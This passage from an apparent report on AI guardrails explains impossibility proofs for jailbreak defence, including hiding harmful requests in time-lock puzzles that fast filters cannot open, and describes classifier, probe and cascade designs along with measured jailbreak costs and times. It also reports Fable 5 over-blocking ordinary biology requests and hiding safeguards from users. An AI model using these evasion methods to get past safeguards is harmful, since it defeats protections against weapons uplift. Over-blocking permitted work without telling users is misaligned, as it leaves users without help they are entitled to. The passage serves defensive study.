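where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Training makes α small. The theorem is that if α is above zero and the components are different enough, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

The proof works like a detective weighing evidence. The model continues a text in the style the text suggests, so each sentence of the prompt shifts the balance between the two components. Suppose each sentence of a certain prompt is, on average, e^β times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one. The bad component starts with odds of about α, and after m sentences its odds are about α × e^(βm). They reach even when m = log(1/α)/β. To bring the model's behaviour within a small distance ε of the bad component's, the theorem requires

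(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

sentences. A better-trained model has a smaller α and needs a longer prompt, but the length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for Meta's Llama models, using behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. They put log(1/α) between 18 and 30, which gives the bad component a weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They put β between 5 and 20. On those figures, between one and six sentences would make the odds even. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 0.3 to 1.4 sentences. So training can make bad behaviour extremely rare in ordinary use without making it much harder to bring out on purpose.

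They tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model. They trained a copy to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad component, and gave the original model longer and longer stretches of the copy's text. The fitted curve implied a turning point at about three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed at roughly that length. Adding the standard safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. Their theory predicts that in a conversation the model's own polite replies counteract the user's text, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

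Their estimate of β for the model was about five times as high after that training as before it. They conjecture that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

Even a three-sentence prompt can be hard to find. It might contain 60 tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^282 sequences of that length, far too many for a blind search. Wolf and colleagues avoided the search by using a badly behaved copy of the model to write the prompts. An attacker on a closed platform has no such copy and would need some substitute.

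The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The bad component has to stay bad whatever the prompt, and the good and bad components have to remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. If training could remove the behaviour entirely, α would be zero and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem also leaves out any separate filter that might stop the prompt before it reaches the model. The experiments concern attitudes, which can be changed without any technical knowledge, so they don't show that a prompt of a few sentences would produce a correct answer to a difficult technical question.

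Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, add the assumption that the trained model still gives meaningful answers, so it can't respond to everything with the same sentence. For a given harmful topic, they count a jailbreak when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a set threshold. The attacker can reword the request, but can shift the probabilities of the model's answers only by a limited amount.

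The result is that the attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak is at least 1 − K(1 − F). F is roughly the proportion of possible ways of spreading the probability that are harmful or close enough for the attacker to make harmful. K measures how strongly training has concentrated the model in the part the attacker can't reach. If F is 0.9 and K is 2, the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time. If training raises K to 20, this lower bound becomes −1, which gives no information because a probability can't be below zero.

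The theorem therefore matters only if training has worked poorly enough. Su and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because there are far more ways to write a harmful answer than developers can counter with safe ones. But the number of harmful answers doesn't determine their probability, since a model can give nearly all its probability to a few refusals even when it could write an enormous number of harmful answers. How far rewording can shift that probability is an assumption of the theorem and has to be measured by experiment.

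### Puzzles that a fast filter cannot open

Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) give the most careful of these proofs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They ask whether a developer could make an untrusted model safe with a filter that has no access to the model's internal workings. The filter has to be much faster than the model, since otherwise the developer could use the filter in the model's place. It also has to let harmless prompts through, so it can't block everything.

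Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a way of hiding a message so that anyone can read it after a certain amount of computing but not much sooner. In a small example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it 1,000 times, dividing by 77 at each step and keeping only the remainder. A solver who doesn't know the prime factors of 77 has to do the squarings one after another, because each step needs the result of the last, so a second computer doesn't help.

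The puzzle's maker has a shortcut. They know that 77 is 7 × 11, so they multiply 6 by 10 to get 60 and find the remainder when 2^1000 is divided by 60, which is 16. The rules of arithmetic guarantee that 2^16 leaves the same remainder on division by 77 as the full calculation. That remainder is 9, and finding it takes only a few steps. Because 77 is easy to factor, real puzzles use the product of two enormous primes, so that only their maker knows the factors. Nobody has proved that everyone else must do the full calculation, but decades of experience in cryptography support that assumption.

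The attacker uses the answer to the puzzle as a key to lock a harmful request. A filter might flag a prompt that contains a string of random-looking numbers, so the attacker also disguises the locked request. Ball and colleagues do this by using the puzzle and the locked request in place of the random numbers that guide a language model's choice of words. The resulting text looks like any other harmless prompt from the same source, but anyone who knows the method can work backwards from the words to the puzzle.

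They can then prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts such that the model obeys the harmful prompts but responds to innocent ones almost exactly as an ordinary model would. If the puzzles are secure, any filter that runs much faster than the model will block innocent prompts about as often as harmful ones, because it can't tell them apart. In this artificial setting, the attacker needs little computing power to produce the harmful prompts.

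Here, "much faster" means that the filter's running time is far below t^ε, where t is the number of steps needed to open the puzzle and ε is an exponent between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε is 0.5 and the puzzle takes a trillion steps, the theorem covers filters that run for far fewer than a million steps. A filter with 1% of the model's computing power could run for ten billion steps. It might still fail to open the puzzle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* describes the result as covering any safety system that uses less computing power than the model, which is broader than the proof supports.

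The larger gap between the theorem and real platforms is the model itself. Ball and colleagues construct one that recovers the hidden puzzle from every prompt, solves it and follows the instructions inside. They admit that this behaviour is contrived. No developer would build such a model on purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT resembles it. The model is also chosen before the filter, and it defeats every fast filter that anyone might later put in front of it. This rules out a general recipe for filters that works on any model, but a particular filter on a particular model could still be very good.

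Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had looked purely theoretical to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Quanta Magazine reports that a later team got forbidden answers from several commercial AI systems, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, by exploiting the difference in power between filter and model. This is evidence that the weakness exists in practice, though developers may still be able to close the particular gaps the team used.

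Checking the answers instead of the prompts doesn't restore the guarantee. Ball and colleagues construct a case in which even a filter with more computing power than the model can't tell harmful answers from safe ones. The case relies on a standard of harm that they also construct, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is more relevant to answers whose harm is hard to spot, such as a long business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers.

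Ball and colleagues conclude that, in practice, nobody can guarantee a model's safety purely from the outside. The theorem doesn't cover a classifier that reads the model's internal state, or one with computing power comparable to the model's. They point out that the second option raises the question of how to make the classifier itself trustworthy.

### From existence to cost

None of these proofs gives an attacker's cost per success on a real platform. Vassilev emphasises that his proof doesn't show how to construct a prompt that breaks the guardrails, which he sees as an opportunity for defenders. A prompt that worked against the old guardrails may fail after an update, so he wants developers to search for new attacks and add rules against each one they find.

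An updated set of rules is still finite, so by his reasoning another prompt will always get past it. Recommending more rules therefore makes sense only if the next prompt is harder to find than the last, which depends on how many there are. If 1,000 equally obscure prompts work against a guardrail and the developers block ten of them, an attacker's search gets only about 1% longer. If there were just 20, the same ten fixes would double it. The theorems don't establish which case is closer to the truth, and updates could also block groups of related prompts at once.

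NIST quotes Vassilev comparing undiscovered jailbreaks to "zero-day exploits", software flaws known only to the people who found them. He says that finding and using such flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a national government. Language models are harder to defend because people can express the same intention in so many ways. He also warns that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. A company that relies only on its own discoveries may therefore update too late.

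Like the engineers, Vassilev aims for "a new economic equilibrium", in which breaking the system costs more than attackers can spend. He concedes that maintaining it may be expensive, and calls this "the cost of even partial security".

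## How do the strongest guardrails work, and what do they cost users?

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of what its main guardrail, Constitutional Classifiers, stops and of its drawbacks in computing power and refused requests. The name refers to the "constitution" its training starts from, a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The first versions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the classifier that blocks biology requests to Fable 5 is also trained from a constitution.

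### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds the system. Staff first write lists of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on the topics in both lists. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, so the classifier has to learn what a request means, not just which words it contains. Anthropic also adds harmless material from contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

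Including examples from the permitted list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because they showed more precisely where the forbidden material begins.

Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and blocks forbidden requests. It also blocks prompts that try to set up a code with the model, which would make the answer unreadable to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. The output classifier estimates after each token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it can halt the answer partway through. In training, it makes a prediction after every token of an example and receives a penalty each time, based on whether the complete answer was harmful.

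The output classifier can't withdraw text that the user has already seen, so it has to stop harmful answers early. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful information by the time the classifier stopped them.

### What the 2025 tests measured

Sharma and colleagues tested a very strict prototype on human attackers and a more practical version on a fixed collection of attacks, and the two sets of results are easy to confuse.

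For the human test, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part and, judging by usage logs, spent around 4,700 hours on it, or at least 3,000. Each participant had to get answers to the same ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions across all their reports.

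One report seemed to answer all ten questions because of a software fault in the service around the output classifier. The classifier correctly flagged answers, but the service let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no commercial service could accept. The practical version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In the collection of jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The refusal rate for real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

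So the 3,000 hours of human effort tested a prototype that was too strict to sell, and the low refusal rate came from a different system that had faced only attacks prepared in advance. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by building a practical version with the prototype's wider coverage. It did better than the prototype on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic. But the red-teamers had written those prompts against the prototype, and might have found others if they had attacked the new version.

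The same sample shows how much each layer of the prototype contributed. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusal training therefore did little against people trying hard to get past it.

The tests concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur would need correct help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation for a 50-step process. An amateur using an unguarded AI model has a 95% chance of completing each step, so the chance of completing all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With the classifiers, the amateur gets full detail on 60% of the steps and partial detail on the rest, where the chance of success is 50%. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and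 the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million. They assume that every step is equally hard and that nobody recovers from a mistake. An amateur could go back and ask what went wrong, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

### Where to set the threshold

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers in the practical version. They kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the false positive rate could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

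On a popular platform, even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can block many harmless requests. Suppose a platform receives 10 million harmless requests a day and 1,000 harmful ones, and its classifier blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones. (These figures are invented.) The classifier would wrongly block 50,000 requests a day and correctly block 950, so fewer than one in 50 blocked requests would be harmful.

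Now suppose the designers lower the threshold. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests, but the false positive rate rises to 2%. The platform blocks another 40 harmful requests a day and another 150,000 harmless ones. An attacker's per-attempt success rate falls from 5% to 1%, so the average number of attempts per success rises from 20 to 100. Annoying customers with 150,000 more mistaken refusals a day might be reasonable if the 40 harmful requests were about nerve agents, but it would be absurd if they were for rude jokes.

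False positives are also unevenly distributed. The practical classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The 0.38-point average therefore greatly understates how often a professional chemist would encounter false positives. Sharma and colleagues think the main cause is that small classifiers don't understand advanced chemistry well enough, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

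### Reading the question and the answer together

Further attacks on the 2025 design exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. The output classifier checked answers without the question, so it could miss an answer that looked harmful only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as it is generated, together with the prompt.

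The attacks the researchers studied made the model less useful to the attacker too. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The size of the gap between the two worried the researchers, because it suggested that someone could find an attack that weakened the model less.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair because it reads everything together. Cunningham and colleagues offset this with a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the better classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

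Most of the remaining compute goes to the first check. If the better classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses about a third of a unit. Checking every exchange with the smaller one and a tenth of them with the better one takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average, and the first check accounts for 77% of that. Making the better classifier more efficient would hardly help, so the researchers needed a first check that used almost no compute.

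### Classifiers inside the model

They found one in the linear probe, a simpler relative of the probe that Khatri and colleagues built. It multiplies each of the numbers that the model has computed for a token by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a is the list of numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score is

σ(w · a + b)

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To stop one odd token from triggering a block, Cunningham and colleagues average the sum over 16 neighbouring tokens during training.

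A probe needs little computation because it uses numbers the model has already produced. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Besides being inexpensive to run, a probe may narrow the gap in ability between filter and model that Ball and colleagues' proof relies on, because it reads the strong model's own internal state. If the model has to decipher a disguised request before it can answer, some trace of the deciphered meaning may appear in that state, where a probe could detect it. However, the probe may not learn to recognise the right traces.

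The 2026 evidence is encouraging. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, Cunningham and colleagues' best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks, so combining them worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

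*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also built a cascade that allows prompts the probe scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above a higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

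Kramár and colleagues' probes had trouble with long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over every token, so ten suspicious tokens in a prompt of 10,000 make up only 0.1% of the average. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much. The team instead designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens, which improved accuracy on long prompts without the extra training.

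They acknowledge a more serious limit: their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". A probe can narrow the gap between what the filter and the model can interpret and still have blind spots that a persistent attacker will find.

### The finished system

Anthropic's final design runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Since the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 units in the earlier cascade to about 0.055, which explains the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

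The comparison covers four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
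| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final design) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final design. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail. The paid volunteers also failed to find such a jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts using automated tools found one after substantial effort.

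The saving in computing power is large and clear. The improvement in security is harder to judge because the counts are small. If the final design were no more secure than the 2025 design, and the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems were spread randomly across the attempts, the final design would still have had one or none about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

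The improvement for users is smaller than the main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a sevenfold reduction. But their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so most of the reduction came before the probe was added. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a platform with 10 million requests a day would still block 5,000 of them, some correctly.

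### The safety margin of Fable 5

These low refusal rates came from classifiers that covered only a few subjects and tried to block only clearly dangerous requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model and accepted many more false positives. It did this to offer the model's other abilities widely while lowering the risk of helping an attacker.

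The cybersecurity classifiers have to deal with many dual-use requests, meaning requests that could serve either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
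| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Some items on the prohibited list are also part of a defender's normal work. Anthropic prohibits them because it thinks they help attackers much more than they help defenders.

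The categories depend partly on what other models can do. A software flaw that only Fable 5 can find is high-risk, but it becomes low-risk once several rival models can find it. That makes sense as a way to limit uplift, but it makes the input classifier's task very hard. A programmer who asks for a code check can't say in advance how obscure the flaws are, and this may become clear only in the model's answer.

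In Anthropic's early data, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, which notes that nobody has independently verified the figure. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. Like the chemistry average, it is also a poor guide to the effect on people who work in a blocked field.

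Biologists were the clearest example of users hindered by strong guardrails. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and test results. It says it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

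The size of that reduction suggests that most of the earlier blocks came from crude rules rather than real difficulty in telling good requests from bad. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. But it published no figure for how many harmful requests now get through, so outsiders can see the benefit to users but can't measure any loss of security.

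Users also object when they can't tell that a guardrail is operating. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards on work to develop advanced language models were at first invisible. After strong criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic made them visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Users who know they have been blocked can rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but if the block is hidden, they may mistake a deliberately limited answer for the best the model can do.

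### How OpenAI's design differs

The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage biology filter for GPT-5 checks only whether a conversation is about biology, while the first stage of Anthropic's cascade tries to detect attacks, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Identifying the topic is easier, and an attacker has to hide the whole subject to get past the filter. But OpenAI's approach also sends all harmless biology conversations, including students' homework, to the second stage, which takes more compute. Anthropic's first stage can send on far fewer exchanges, but it has to make a harder judgement with a simpler tool.

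OpenAI has recently put more effort into training the model itself to refuse help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's collection of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal training contributed much more here than Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025, although the tests and the subject were different, and OpenAI chose the requests.

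Astra also has classifiers around it, including some that read its internal state, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. Three of the largest developers now use classifiers that read a model's internal state. OpenAI has also improved the system's ability to take earlier conversations into account, which should make it harder to collect a forbidden answer in harmless-looking pieces, at least from a single account. If the system rates an account as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from that account, so most customers don't face the stricter refusals.

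OpenAI expects the safeguards to disrupt users more at launch than it ultimately wants. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some that have no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI gave no rate for these interruptions when it announced the safeguards. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Better training can improve both because it helps the model tell unsafe requests from harmless ones more accurately, whereas moving a threshold can only improve one at the expense of the other.

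### When attackers and defenders ask the same question

Critics can reply, as Vassilev does in an informal argument about ambiguous language, that no amount of training will separate two identical requests. A company's security team and a burglar may paste in the same code and ask whether it has a flaw. Kramár and colleagues call cybersecurity especially awkward because harmful prompts closely resemble valuable defensive ones, which resemble ordinary coding requests. In biology, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against.

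This objection is correct about any filter that reads only the text. Larger classifiers can fix mistakes that come from not understanding chemistry, and better rules fixed many of the mistakes in Fable 5's biology filter, but neither can reveal the intentions of a stranger who asks an ordinary question.

The developers argue that a platform can decide how to handle a question without knowing who asked it. Suppose one in every 10,000 people who ask a certain question is malicious. Answering is worthwhile if the benefit to the other 9,999 outweighs the expected harm from that one. It plainly does for debugging, but with detailed work on a dangerous virus, a single bad outcome could outweigh all the benefits, so the platform blocks everybody and accepts the false positives. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, and when it allows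 searches for flaws that other tools would find anyway.

Developers can also make a wrong decision less disruptive. A biologist whose question goes to Opus 5, for example, still gets an answer from a capable model. Developers can look for information outside the prompt as well, such as an account's history or a professional's credentials. Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and who authorised it, and both companies are developing versions for vetted users.

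This policy mostly burdens honest specialists, because they are the most likely to ask the questions that the platform blocks for everyone. The policy also depends on estimates that nobody can make with confidence, such as the proportion of malicious users and the damage that one of them could do. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If they can get what they need from requests in the permitted categories, they don't need a jailbreak.

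## How long do guardrails hold against skilled attackers?

Skilled attackers who do need a jailbreak have a good chance of finding one. The main evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation whose red-teamers test the leading companies' models. In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as they would have without safeguards. In February 2026 AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* repeated that the institute had broken every model it had tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences from academic research.

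AISI's result goes further than the impossibility proofs because its testers found prompts that work. No system AISI has tested is secure in the strictest sense, which is that no attack exists. But the testers are specialists who do this every day, and because they work with the companies, they don't risk losing their accounts. Whether the platforms are secure in the weaker sense, that nobody can break them with reasonable effort, depends on how long the testers took.

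### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures effort by the working time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, they attacked the biology safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because an existing public attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

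Two searches are a small sample, and luck affects how long each one takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would still last at least 42 times as long as the first in about one case in 43. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain. Under the same assumption, a single seven-hour search gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about two to 280 hours.

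Seven hours is also only one working day, and the resulting jailbreak stays useful until the company finds out and blocks it.

The same team's jailbreak times varied widely with what the attacker wanted. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the newest models also varied between companies, from around 30 minutes to around five hours. Open-weight models were easier still to jailbreak, by a factor of 15 according to the talk's summary.

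This helps explain why public accounts of jailbreaking conflict so badly. A company and a social media user can both be truthful when the company reports that its new model resisted attack for hours and the user reports breaking it quickly, because the company tested biology requests and the user tried to get insults.

Davies attributes the improvement to investment. AISI found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, although when Davies started in the field, some people thought models would become hard to jailbreak once they were clever enough to recognise what an attacker was doing. AISI used data from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked many different models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10%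 of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models did slightly better on average, but the trend was nowhere near a 40-fold improvement.

The competition is good evidence that capability alone doesn't bring security. It is weaker evidence that investment does, because Davies infers this from what the companies did in the meantime, such as adding classifiers and training models specifically to resist attacks. He didn't compare versions of the same model that differed only in their safeguards. OpenAI's own testing fits his explanation, though. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in a jailbreak test of the model alone, without the finished product's filters. Any large gain in the product's security would therefore have had to come from the filters.

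### FAR.AI's price list

AISI doesn't name the models in its comparisons, so a customer can't use them to choose a platform. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, published a comparison with names and prices, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It tested the leading models of four companies on five kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

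The researchers started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together from knowledge of what tends to work. Some attacks included a scripted follow-up message, but none changed in response to the model's replies.

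For each category of danger, Timm and colleagues wrote 72 harmful requests. Half were technical questions with no innocent use they could identify, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per category. An attack that succeeded on at least four went on to 24 more requests, and one that succeeded on at least half of those went on to the full set. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a category (75%).

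| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,200) |

Skill made a large difference on models that had universal jailbreaks to find. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so these increases came from general experience alone. An attacker who could also study each model's answers might do even better.

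The two low prices are averages. Timm and colleagues divided everything they spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, so the $58 figure comes from spending about $3,700 to find 63. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it works reliably. For an attacker who tests each candidate on eight requests and then checks the promising ones on about 100, Timm and colleagues estimate a cost of $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the kind of danger.

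Biology was the exception. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for either of the weaker models, and the expert's attacks didn't produce one for Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), omits this exception and describes $58 as enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain.

Timm and colleagues also sent the same requests without any jailbreak, and the results suggest a reason for the exception. Before Gemini had generated a word, Google's platform rejected at least 97% of the biology requests, fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests and none in the other three categories. The random search therefore succeeded in every category except biology, the only one where this separate check blocked nearly all requests. Grok showed a similar pattern, although its platform also blocked 39% of the chemistry requests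 and the search still succeeded there.

This is close to the comparison that Davies lacked, since the model and the attacks are the same and the outer check differs. But the companies may also have trained their models more carefully on biology. The AI grader that judged the answers also missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, more than in any other category, so some universal biology jailbreaks may have gone uncounted.

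Across all categories, the grader missed 24% of successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so the totals in the table are more likely too low than too high. But nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so a universal jailbreak in this test produces specific, relevant instructions that may or may not work.

The two models that held up seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Fable 5's platform rejected every plain request in all five categories before the model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's platform rejected most of the biology and cyber requests but hardly any chemistry requests, so for chemistry it must have relied on the model's own refusals or on checks made while the model was answering. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also survived every attack.

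Newer models aren't automatically safer. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four categories stayed about the same or rose. Timm and colleagues consider these weaknesses avoidable because other companies' defences already stop the same attacks. They attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which agrees with Davies's account.

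### What a failed search proves

The zeros in the table are the strongest results for the engineering view, and the easiest to misread. Each of the 1,000 attempts tested a combination of techniques, which counted as a success only if it worked on most of a category. Even though all 1,000 failed, the true share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks could still be as high as about 0.3%. We can infer little from this about how often an attacker could get a single harmful answer.

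FAR.AI's random search drew from a pool of more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The search's results are therefore consistent with the pool containing anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5.

The $14,200 figure is a calculated average, and nobody spent that amount looking for universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues took the highest rate consistent with 1,000 failures, about one universal jailbreak in every 333 combinations, and worked out what an attacker would pay on average to find one. If universal jailbreaks are rarer, the average cost is higher, and if the pool contains none, the attacker will never find one. The cost also depends on luck. At a rate of one in 333, half of all attackers would succeed before spending $9,900.

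The same $14,200 figure appears for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on the two weaker models. The test provides no evidence beyond that amount, so we can't tell from it which of these is the hardest to break.

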